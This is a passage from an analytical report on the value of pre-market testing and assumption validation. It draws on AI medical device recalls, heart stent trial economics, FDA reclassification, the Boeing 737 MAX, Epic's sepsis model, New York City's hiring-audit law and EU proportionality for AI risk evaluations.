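Lee and colleagues found that the type of company mattered more than validation. The odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for publicly traded companies, with an interval of 2.4 to 14.6. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch quickly. A simpler explanation is that public companies sell more units, so more people can notice a fault. These companies made 53% of the devices but 99% of the recalled units. Adjusting for company type only partly accounts for differences in units sold, because one public company's device may be used in ten hospitals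 and another's in a thousand.

A recall happens only if somebody notices a problem and the manufacturer acts on it. If a chatbot's wrong advice keeps a patient at home and nobody notices the link, there is no recall. Lee and colleagues also couldn't count ordinary software updates that fixed faults but that nobody labelled as recalls. A company that looks hard for faults can therefore have more recalls than one that doesn't.

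Of the 182 recall events, 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement, which a clinical study might have caught. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which no test of an algorithm's accuracy would reveal.

More rigorous studies were not associated with fewer recalls in the data that Ren and colleagues analysed, which were published in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. Manufacturers recalled one of the 193 devices known to have a retrospective study and four of the 53 with a prospective study, including randomised trials. These numbers are too small to show that better trials lead to more recalls, and manufacturers probably run better trials for riskier devices, which could explain the difference. More than half of the reported studies also had no stated design, and knowing those designs could change the comparison completely.

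The same pattern appears in medical devices of all kinds. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) followed 28,556 devices for two to twelve years. The hazard of recall was 2.7 times as high for devices that went through premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence, as for those with 510(k) clearance. For the most serious recalls, it was 7.3 times as high. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices, which regulators also watch more closely afterward. If risk can outweigh the effect of testing here, it could also distort the comparisons among AI devices, in either direction.

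Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a recorded problem of use, such as people not using the software as its maker expected. The adjusted hazard ratio for recall was 3.3, with an interval of 0.97 to 10.7. This fits the idea that false assumptions about users lead to failures. But the analysis doesn't separate reports made before a recall from those made after it, and a recall may itself prompt reports.

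*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* used AI to extract facts about testing from FDA documents and link them to later reports of problems, which had been too laborious to do by hand on a large scale. On facts other than the earlier device that each submission cites, the program agreed with human readers 80% of the time on average, while the human readers agreed with each other 86% of the time. A larger dataset built this way would narrow the intervals, but it would not solve the problem that riskier devices get more testing.

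### What extra testing was worth for heart stents

Economists have had more success with coronary stents, small metal mesh tubes that hold open the arteries of the heart. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) used a difference between EU and American rules. From 2004 to 2013, both required evidence that a stent was safe, but the United States usually also required a large randomised trial of how well it worked. On average, European doctors could choose among 39 stents and American doctors among 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States an average of ten months later. Among products with published trials, the median stent was tested on 1,313 patients before entering the American market and 280 before entering the EU market.

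Because the European and American markets differ in many ways, Grennan and Town compared stents already on sale in Europe, some of which were undergoing American trials. As the trials went on, European hospitals used the stents in trials more, and their use of them became steadier. Neither change occurred for the other stents. Uncertainty about the two groups had been about equal when they went on sale, so the most plausible explanation is that European doctors were learning from the American trials.

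The researchers then built a model to work out how much testing is best. It assumes that doctors dislike uncertainty, so they choose a stent according to

expected quality − (ρ/2) × σ²

where σ² is the variance of their beliefs about its quality and ρ is how strongly they dislike risk. Testing reduces the variance:

σ²(T) = 1 / (a + b + cT)

Here a is what doctors know before any testing (roughly 10), b is the information from the EU's required tests (roughly 19), c is the information from each further month of an American-style trial (roughly 1.6), and T is the number of further months. The table gives the results if testing affects only doctors' knowledge and the stents on sale stay the same.

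| Testing before sale | Uncertainty (σ) | Average disappointment per stent | Examined patients who get a stent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | $1,096 | 12.5% |
| EU requirements | 0.19 | $560 | 24.0% |
| EU plus 6 months | 0.16 | $429 | 26.4% |
| EU plus 12 months | 0.14 | $348 | 27.9% |
| EU plus 18 months | 0.13 | $292 | 29.0% |
| EU plus 30 months | 0.11 | $221 | 30.3% |

Disappointment is the money value of the gap between how good doctors expected their chosen stent to be and how good it was. Doctors tend to pick the stents they overrate, so on average the stents turn out worse than expected. The first months of testing reduce disappointment the most. Without any testing, doctors would use about half as many stents as they do under the EU's rules, so some testing makes the market larger.

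Each month of testing also delays the stent and costs the manufacturer $1.6m, and some manufacturers may give up. Grennan and Town added up the benefits to patients and manufacturers over ten years, subtracted the costs and found the length of trial that gave the highest total. They did this first assuming that every manufacturer still enters the market, and then assuming that manufacturers stay out if their expected profits don't cover the cost of the trial.

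The best trial length was 16 to 17 months longer than the EU required. The published estimate of the EU's gain from trials of that length is 3.9–6.3% of the total benefit from stents, ignoring what Europeans already learn from American trials. Accounting for that reduces the gain to 1.0–2.7%, and the lower figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because the EU benefited from American testing, it would have lost an estimated 6.4% if the United States had dropped its extra requirements.

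American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best policy in the model. This conclusion is less certain than the one about the EU, because it assumes that American doctors value stents and learn about them as European doctors do.

Grennan and Town also changed the model's assumptions one at a time. Each range in this table runs from the case where some manufacturers stay out to the case where all enter.

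| Change to the model | Best extra months of trial | Gain in total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16–17 | 3.9–6.3% |
| Trials cost twice as much | 7–17 | 2.4–6.3% |
| Trials cost five times as much | 0–17 | 0.0–6.3% |
| Half the uncertainty about new stents | 0–1 | 0.0–0.1% |
| Twice the uncertainty | 18–19 | 10.2–13.1% |
| Each month is a fifth as informative | 0–1 | 0.0–0.1% |
| Each month is five times as informative | 9–11 | 12.6–14.5% |

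As in the value-of-information calculations, extra testing is worth almost nothing if people already know the answer or the test reveals little. More informative trials can be shorter and still do much more good. The result also gives a reason to require trials by law, since manufacturers often gain less from trials than they pay for them and so may not run them voluntarily, even when society as a whole would benefit.

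Both markets required safety tests, so the model provides little evidence about the effects of requiring none. It also takes the set of invented stents as given, so it can't count products that nobody developed because approval looked too expensive.

### Learning after sale

Post-market surveillance means collecting evidence about a product while people use it. If this works well, a regulator can ask for less testing before sale, and patients get the product sooner.

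Grennan and Town estimate that doctors and hospitals learned practically nothing about the quality of stents from ordinary use. They point out that nobody systematically linked the stents hospitals used to patients' outcomes. A doctor who implants a few dozen stents and sees some patients return can't easily tell whether the stent or the patient's artery caused the problem.

They then asked what would happen if surveillance provided as much information as a clinical trial at no extra cost. Trials beyond the EU's requirements would become unnecessary, and the total benefit would rise by 15–18%. They put the upper end at $576m a year for the United States. This is an upper limit because real surveillance costs money and patients aren't assigned to stents at random. If surveillance is less informative, the best policy again includes longer trials before sale. Surveillance can therefore replace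 some testing before sale, but how much depends on who records the outcomes and whether anyone analyses them.

The EU has since tightened its device rules. Grennan and Town, writing on the LSE business blog, called this a step in the right direction but warned against applying the stent results too widely. The effect on innovation is still uncertain. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, until 2026 the claim that delay under the new rules reduces innovation rested largely on manufacturers' self-reports.

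### When the FDA relaxed its rules

The best evidence against requiring more testing comes from medical devices for which the FDA relaxed its requirements. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examines device types that the FDA moved to a lower risk class. The FDA moved 12 types, including some soft contact lenses, from high to moderate risk, so their manufacturers no longer needed premarket approval. It also moved dozens of types, such as ventilator tubing, from moderate to low risk, where most manufacturers only have to register. Rogers compared each type before and after the change with similar types whose rules stayed the same. The two groups had followed similar trends before the change, which makes it more likely that the change caused the later differences.

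| | High to moderate risk | Moderate to low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | At least 140% more | About 62% more, but uncertain |
| New companies | 600% more, by FDA submissions | 72% more, by patents |
| Prices of procedures using the devices | No clear change | 32% lower |
| Serious harm | No clear change, possibly more hospitalisations | 61–71% fewer hospitalisations |

The 600% increase was from a low base of one new company every ten years for each type of device. Even so, the least experienced companies increased their submissions by about 850% and the most experienced by about 50%, which supports the argument that approval costs burden newcomers most. Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies in which activities related to the FDA cost an average of $24m by the 510(k) route and $75m with premarket approval. The companies reported these figures themselves, and the figures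 cover more than testing.

The price results are less stable. ProMarket's *For the FDA Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023), an earlier account, reported that prices fell by roughly 35% for devices that moved from high to moderate risk, but the 2025 version finds no clear change for them. The 32% fall for the other devices depends on using an AI model to match devices to the procedures that use them. When human coders did the matching, the fall was less than half as large.

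Most surprisingly, harm fell after the FDA stopped reviewing lower-risk devices. Rogers's main explanation is legal liability. In the United States, a company that has met the FDA's requirements can often use that as a defence when an injured patient sues. Once a device no longer needs clearance, its maker loses this defence and so risks more by selling an unsafe design. Likewise, the firm in the earlier worked example would have bought the test voluntarily if it had had to pay for outsiders' losses.

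Rogers tested this explanation in two ways. Safety improved more at large companies, which can't escape a big claim by going bankrupt, than at small ones. And when the FDA relaxed the rules in 2015 for devices that had no such legal protection to lose, safety didn't improve. Both results fit the liability explanation well, though large companies may also differ from small ones in other ways, such as having more safety engineers.

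The data on harm have a serious weakness. *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response by the economist Fiedler to an earlier draft, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events grew in stages. Reports from hospitals started in 1991, from distributors in 1993 and from manufacturers in 1996. Many of the moves from moderate to low risk happened soon after 1996. A comparison of two types of device before 1996 may therefore be a poor guide to how they would have compared later, when many more reports came in. Rogers's current version adds checks, such as dividing harm by the number of procedures and looking at the share of reports that are serious. These checks deal better with changes in how much people use a device than with changes in who reports.

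Rogers also estimates when it is safe to relax the rules. Older device types did better after the change, and the predicted effect on safety went from harmful to helpful at about 30 years for moves from high to moderate risk and 63 years for moves from moderate to low. These ages are rough, and with a different measure of serious events, the relationship with age was no longer statistically significant at the usual level for either kind of move.

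This evidence conflicts less with the stent results than it first appears to. The FDA moved devices out of the high-risk class that it already thought it could control with lighter rules, and Fiedler notes that they were very different from those that stayed. By then, doctors and manufacturers had learned how these products fail. In the stent model, halving the uncertainty makes further testing almost worthless. Rogers accepts the case for reviewing high-risk, groundbreaking products but disputes it for established ones.

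### The cost of being first

Some of the burden comes from not knowing what the regulator wants. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, used FDA approvals from 1977 to 2007 to compare the first device of a new kind with the ones that followed. The first devices spent 34% longer in the approval process, about 28 months instead of 21 (a difference of 7.2 months). By Stern's rough calculation, the delay costs more than 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

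Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, which makes the delay harder to justify as time reviewers needed to understand new technology. Approval times fell considerably once the FDA published objective guidelines for the type of device. Part of this drop may have come from reviewers' growing experience, since an agency usually gains some before it writes guidelines. Still, the finding suggests that a regulator can reduce delay without reducing testing by saying in advance which tests it will accept. PerceptIn, the self-driving vehicle company that had to design its own test, would have benefited from such guidance.

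Small companies were less likely to be pioneers in Stern's data, which is consistent with delay hurting them more. Similarly, Chandra, Kao and colleagues found that an FDA programme for promising drugs shortened clinical development by 23% without affecting their later safety, and helped less experienced companies most. The programme covers only selected drugs, so this doesn't show that shorter trials would be enough for every product.

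### From stents to software that changes

A stent stays the same after a hospital buys it, so trial results stay useful for years. In the stent model, information only accumulates, but software updates can make earlier results less informative. Suppose a developer completes twelve months of trials beyond the EU's requirements, then releases an update that might make the product better or worse. If the typical change is 0.12 on the model's scale, compared with a spread of 0.31 between new stents, doctors would be as uncertain as they were before the extra year, and the extra trials would have been useful only until the update.

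This has some precedent. Dubin and colleagues cite research in which high-risk devices went through a median of between 6.5 and 50 approved modifications each, some with little or no clinical data. But AI can also get worse when nobody changes it, for example when a hospital's patient population shifts or the hospital upgrades its scanners (*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*). For such products, the stent results support testing at launch but probably understate how much monitoring should follow.

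Developers can withdraw faulty software overnight, whereas a stent stays in the patient. A chatbot can also keep a record of every conversation, which makes it cheap to check task assumptions, such as whether patients' messages still resemble the test cases. But people in the stent market learned almost nothing from years of use because nobody linked products to patient outcomes, and chatbot logs would not provide that link either.

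Cardiologists who choose stents are specialists who follow the latest trials closely. Hospital managers who buy AI tools may not be, and patients who use a chatbot aren't. A trial reduces uncertainty only for people who hear about it and understand it. This weakens the argument that buyers will favor products with good evidence, and makes a regulator's decision to approve or refuse a product more important.

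On the other hand, the chatbot trial suggests that there is a lot to learn about these products before launch. The fall from 95% to 34% shows that a buyer can still be very uncertain after seeing a benchmark score, and in the stent model greater uncertainty makes testing more valuable. If recruiting users for a software study is also quicker than recruiting patients for an implant study, each month of testing would provide more information, and the best study would be short.

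Rogers's results offer little support for relying on lawsuits instead. Chatbots that advise patients are much less than 30 years old, and people are still discovering how they fail. A patient who stayed at home after a bad answer may never learn that it was wrong, and a start-up may have too little money to pay damages. Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer has a reason to check their products. To set a price, the insurer would have to estimate how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice in real use, and it would need much the same tests as the hospital to do so.

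## Case reports: an untested assumption, a late validation and an audit rule with little effect

Recall statistics cover many products, but they don't show how a false assumption gets past the people whose job is to find it. Investigators have reconstructed this for an airliner model that had two fatal crashes, and researchers have done something similar for a widely used hospital alarm. State auditors have also examined a New York City law on hiring software. The problem there was that employers had to pay for tests, but hardly anyone learned much from the results.

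### The Boeing 737 MAX

The software at fault in the 737 MAX was conventional automation, not machine learning. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, and Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted part of the tail to push the nose down. A high reading from one sensor, which measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air, was enough to activate MCAS. If the pilots reversed the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the tail again five seconds later.

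Boeing had to judge how dangerous it would be if MCAS activated by mistake. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a later review by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it without exceptional skill, immediately trim away the extra force on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure. Boeing therefore classed the hazard as "major", the second-lowest of four levels. The level determines how much protection the design, procedures and training must provide.

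These are outcome assumptions, and Boeing tested them by putting pilots in a simulator and moving the tail as MCAS would. But it didn't simulate the faulty sensor that might cause this movement. A faulty sensor also makes the control column shake and triggers warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The test therefore relied on a further assumption, that pilots would face the fault without these distractions.

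The NTSB doesn't estimate the cost of a more realistic test. Boeing already had the simulator, the pilots and the scenario, so adding the missing warnings would probably have cost very little compared with developing an airliner.

Boeing already had a result that contradicted its assumption. The US House Transportation Committee (2020), which investigated the crashes, found that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. The pilot called the situation "catastrophic". CBS News reports that the result dated from 2012 and appeared in six internal reports, but that Boeing told neither its customers nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft.

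In October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and all 189 people on board died. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They switched off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again and landed safely.

After the crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, adding a description of the symptoms and an instruction to use the existing procedure. In March 2019 the same kind of fault occurred on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The flight data suggest that the crew did switch off the trim, but the aircraft stayed out of balance and hard to hold level. The trim seems to have been on again about half a minute before impact, when MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The crash killed 157 people. Adding instructions to a manual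 is cheap, but the fix still depended on pilots responding correctly under pressure.

Given the 346 deaths, a better simulator test would have been worth almost any price if its result had changed the design. But it might not have, because Boeing's managers had the 10-second result for years and kept the lower hazard level. A second bad result could have gone into a seventh internal report without changing the design. The managers' response to the first result is the strongest evidence in the case, and it is more about who sees a test result than whether anyone runs the test.

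Accounts differ on whether Boeing repeated its safety assessments after it extended MCAS to lower speeds. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says the company failed to re-run them on the updated software. The NTSB notes that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator after the change and left the hazard level unchanged. Both could be true if Boeing repeated only part of the work.

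The NTSB made seven recommendations. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every warning that might accompany a failure, for the 737 MAX and all other airliners. It also asked for validated methods of checking assumptions about pilots. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already described the existing methods as not "very satisfactory".

An industry working group convened by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, or GAMA (2023), later made 15 recommendations, including some on pilots' response times. The European regulator has also proposed a structured method for validating assumptions about crew behaviour, according to FlightGlobal. Neither proposal by itself obliges a manufacturer to run a more realistic test.

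### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals checked less when they adopted a sepsis alarm from Epic, the records company whose mortality model Stanford audited. The alarm gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it before anyone had done a large independent check.

Researchers usually grade such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76–0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

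The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains two assumptions behind that score. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, although hospitals bill differently. It also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on such data may partly detect that a doctor is already worried, which is of little use to the doctor.

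In 2021, Michigan researchers published a test of the model based on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. They used a clinical definition of sepsis and ignored scores generated after a clinician had acted. The AUROC fell to 0.63. At the alert setting they examined, the model flagged 18% of stays and missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The researchers worked from existing records, so the main expense was probably staff time, as in the Stanford audit.

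Epic disputed the findings in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to flag many patients, and that each hospital should adjust the setting. It added that the model would likely have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. Both points have some merit. But 183 patients among roughly 6,900 flagged stays is one in 38, and a higher threshold would have missed some of the 183. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, because the AUROC doesn't depend on any single threshold.

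A later study removed even more of the doctors' influence by using only data from before patients received treatment or tests. The model then did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so at its best the model was as good as Epic claimed. Patel and colleagues collected figures ranging from 0.54 to 0.72 within one network of nine hospitals, so a hospital couldn't safely rely on its neighbour's result, let alone the vendor's.

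Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The second row of the table shows results at a setting that catches 60% of sepsis cases.

| | First version | Second version |
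|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better at every site, and its results broadly matched Epic's own figures of 0.83–0.86. It still needs local checking, because to catch 60% of cases, one health system had to set the threshold at 14 and another at 37. The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If the model misses all of them, it catches about 42% of cases there rather than 60%.

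The dates don't show that the 2021 study prompted this improvement. Epic says it began work on the new model in February 2021, before the study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The study's criticism may still have sped up the work or changed it.

Many customers didn't switch models after the findings, either. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used the original model. Some may have checked it on their own patients and found it worked well enough, but Wong and colleagues cite evidence that hospitals commonly install such tools without checking them.

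Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the second version of the model before considering it for use. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it on 198,494 hospital visits without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions of sepsis. On the definition used to train the model, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, a common first step when sepsis is suspected. The old assumption about timing therefore still matters, though much less than it did.

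The Epic case is good evidence that a vendor's score can mislead hundreds of hospitals for years, even when a check on existing records would have exposed the problem. Neither the 2021 study nor the 2026 comparison measured the effect of the alerts on deaths, so the case doesn't show that patients died as a result. A hospital with poor alerts may be no worse off than one with none, unless its staff rely on them or waste time on false ones.

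### New York City's hiring law

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, allows employers to use certain hiring software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group:

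impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. For software that gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this method can't reliably detect bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview. The arithmetic is right, though Filippi and colleagues work for a company that sells audits and may benefit from more demanding rules.

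The rules also don't specify what the auditor should examine. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an audit may cover the software alone or the whole hiring process around it. An audit of the software alone assumes that recruiters treat its recommendations the same way for every group, and nobody has to test that outcome assumption.

In *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper suggests an inventory of all hiring software, a legal review of existing audits, and organised records of every notice to candidates. The article gives no figure for the cost of an audit, but employers may also have to pay for these steps. As with the quality management systems in the EU forecasts, much of the expense could go to things other than testing.

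*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 audits in the first six months. The law's wording is a likely reason, because the law applies only to software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. The city's rules limit this to employers who rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer who weighs the score equally with several other factors is exempt, and employers decide for themselves whether they qualify. Even honest employers may get this wrong, because recruiters who believe they are weighing several factors could still be following the score most of the time.

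The 19 audits therefore don't give a compliance rate. Exempt firms and firms that ignored the law both published nothing, so outsiders can't tell them apart.

Employers who did publish audits faced little scrutiny from the city. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the responsible agency. The agency has agreed to make most of the recommended improvements.

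The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $45,000 for a month. If the city notices about one problem in 17, the expected cost of a month's violation is about $2,600, which is probably less than the cost of a better audit. That estimate applies only to companies whose audits the city reads.

Even an accurate audit is useful only if it changes a decision, and the law doesn't require an employer to act when the audit finds a disparity. Some applicants may still benefit from the results, because they can read the summary and ask for another selection process.

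The case shows that a government can require a test without getting much information from it. It is weaker evidence that the law achieved nothing, because the law's best effect would also be the hardest to observe. An employer that saw a bad result in a private trial audit might have fixed the software or stopped using it, and then had nothing to publish.

### What case reports leave out

All three cases are famous because something went wrong, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often testing is worthwhile. Suppose that 1,000 products each depend on one serious assumption. Their makers test 100 of these assumptions, and 1% of the 900 untested products, or nine, end in disaster.

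| | If testing has no effect | If testing prevents 80% of disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters among the 900 untested | 9 | 9 |
| Disasters among the 100 tested | 1 | 0.2 |
| Share of disasters with an untested assumption | 90% | 98% |

Someone who studied only the disasters in either column would find an untested assumption behind nearly all of them. They couldn't tell a useless test from an excellent one without also studying the products that didn't fail.

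Boeing's other models are one of the missing comparisons, because Boeing told the NTSB that it uses the same assumptions about pilots for all its models. Either those assumptions are usually close enough to the truth, or they are false and other safeguards have prevented crashes. Two accidents in one model aren't enough to tell which is right.

Epic's other tools provide a rarer kind of record. Patel and colleagues compared the company's figures with the average from independent studies:

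| What the tool predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Average in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death (end-of-life care) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |

The deterioration tool performed almost exactly as well as Epic said. Outside researchers tested it in seven studies, more than they did for the sepsis model, but this result is much less well known than the sepsis model's. The studies in this table may be a biased sample. Patel and colleagues suspect that unfavourable results are less likely to be published, which would make the tools look better than they are. The opposite bias is also plausible, since failures make more interesting papers.

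Selection can also hide the benefits of testing. If Boeing had run a realistic simulation in 2016 and redesigned MCAS, nobody would now write about the crashes this prevented. Selection can hide the costs too, because nobody writes about a good product that a company abandoned after a false alarm. It is hard to say which omission is largest.

A rough calculation shows what a regulator would need to know. If a test costs c, a failure costs everyone together L, and people act on a share a of the problems that tests find, then one discovery pays for

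a × L / c

tests, ignoring false alarms. With the €50,000 test and the €5m loss from the earlier worked example, that is 100 tests if people always act. If they act only 13% of the time, the share of drug studies that discussed their own conflicting results, it is 13. So testing is worthwhile if more than one assumption in 100 is dangerously false, or more than one in 13, and a collection of disasters can't supply that rate.

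A register of tests could show whether testing assumptions pays off if organisations entered each test before they knew the result. Raman and colleagues' proposed database of tested assumptions would serve this purpose only if it included tests that found nothing notable. Mass General Brigham's silent trial would belong in it whether or not the hospitals went on to use the model.

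## How regulators decide how much evaluation to demand

Without such a register, regulators have to decide how much testing to demand before they know how often it finds a serious problem. EU law gives them the principle of proportionality, under which a measure must be suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim. The European Commission's AI Office held workshops on applying this principle to tests of the most advanced general-purpose models, and *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) reports the outcomes. Nine of the 22 authors work at the AI Office but write in a personal capacity, so the article isn't official policy. A few authors belong to organisations that test AI models and could gain from stricter requirements.

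### Suitable, necessary and balanced

A suitable evaluation provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest four criteria for judging this:

- **Realistic.** The test resembles real conditions, including messy inputs, missing information and human behaviour.
- **Sensitive.** The score moves when the model's abilities change. A test that every model passes tells the regulator very little.
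- **Specific.** The test measures something that matters for the risk in question.
- **Rigorous.** The result is valid and reliable, and the testers follow technical standards.

The doctors' written cases for the symptom chatbot would probably score well on rigour but badly on realism. Mougan and colleagues also want evaluators to consider how people will access the model and how its output could lead to harm. A regulator who took this seriously would already be asking for some assumption testing.

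An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation provides at least as much information with less burden. Mougan and colleagues count service interruptions as part of the burden, along with the cost of developing and running the test.

Finally, the burden of evaluation must not clearly outweigh its benefit. The regulator should consider how dangerous the model seems, how certain that judgment is, how widely the provider will release the model, and how large the provider is. Constraints that a provider created for itself count for less. For example, a firm that announces a launch date before testing anything would have weak grounds to complain about delay.

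The word "clearly" makes this a lenient standard. EU courts also give regulators some discretion when a decision depends on complex technical evidence. Proportionality therefore rules out absurd demands but doesn't ensure that regulators choose the best one. For example, a regulator could probably demand a test that costs €150,000 but is worth only €120,000.

Mougan and colleagues illustrate the choice with a chart that plots effectiveness against burden. Each testing method is a curve, and each point on the curve is one possible evaluation, because testers can learn more from the same method by accepting more burden, such as running more tasks or using better tools. The frontier consists of the evaluations that no other evaluation beats, so getting more information than one of them provides requires more burden. Necessary evaluations are the ones on the frontier, and balancing means choosing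 among them.

An invented example with four evaluations shows how this works:

| Evaluation | Cost | Dangerous models it catches |
|---|---|---|
| A | €10,000 | 50% |
| B | €50,000 | 75% |
| C | €80,000 | 70% |
| D | €300,000 | 90% |

C fails the necessity requirement because B catches more for less money. The other three are on the frontier. Moving from A to B costs €1,600 for each extra percentage point, while moving from B to D costs about €16,700. If one model in 50 is dangerous and developers fix whatever the test catches, D is worth the extra €250,000 over B only if a missed model does more than about €83m of damage. It is hard to imagine a chatbot that recommends films doing that much damage, but a model that can help attack a power grid may do more.

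### Three tests of hacking ability

The article applies the framework to one scenario, in which an attacker uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. It compares three existing methods:

| Method | What the model has to do | Burden | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit planted flaws after being shown the relevant code | Low | Failure suggests low risk, but success is only a weak sign of danger |
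| BountyBench | Work on a wider range of attack tasks under conditions closer to an expert's | Higher, with several systems to set up | How far the model gets and where it fails |
| CyberGym | Find and exploit flaws from a larger and more varied set | Apparently the highest | A more precise and realistic estimate |

Mougan and colleagues conclude that each method includes some evaluations on the frontier. They give no prices or scores, so this ranking is based on the tests' design, not on measurements of what they cost or reveal.

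A regulator could require the cheapest method first and a more demanding one only if the model does well, much like staged evaluation in health care. Whether this saves money depends on how many models fail the first test. Suppose the cheap test costs €10,000 and the full one €200,000. If 70% of models fail the cheap test convincingly, the average cost per model is €70,000. If only 5% do, the average is €200,000, the same as giving every model only the full test.

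The models that the EU's rules target are the ones most likely to pass the cheap stage, a test that points them to the flawed code. The model whose hacking skills Britain's AI Security Institute measured would probably pass with enough computing, so this stage would only add a little cost and time. The model might fail with a small computing budget, so a regulator would also need to check that a failure wasn't just due to too little computing.

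The framework's largest gap is the lack of an agreed measure of how much information an evaluation provides. When one test is more realistic and another more rigorous, regulators can't tell whether the two are equally informative unless they can say how much realism makes up for a loss of rigour. They need to make that comparison to apply the necessity requirement. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge this gap and list three open problems: how much information is enough, when two evaluations count as equally effective, and how to reduce burden without losing information. They expect regulators to rely partly on value judgements until researchers solve these problems.

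Value-of-information analysis works for heart attack risk scores because doctors know roughly how often patients die. To use it to decide how much testing a new model needs for cyberattack risk, a regulator would have to guess both the probability of an attack and the damage, and those guesses would determine the answer. A more modest step is for researchers who build evaluations to publish what those evaluations cost to develop and run, as Mougan and colleagues recommend. Some benchmark developers already report running costs, which gives regulators some data on costs, though not on benefits.

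### The EU's decision to wait

The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because of concerns about burden. In its November 2025 proposal, the European Commission gave two main reasons for the delay. There were no harmonised standards setting out what would count as compliance for providers, and member states were late in designating national authorities and the outside bodies that carry out conformity assessments. Guidance and compliance tools were also missing. The Commission expected these gaps and delays to raise costs and slow innovation.

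It discusses proportionality in one sentence, asserting that the changes go no further than necessary to reduce burden without lowering the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

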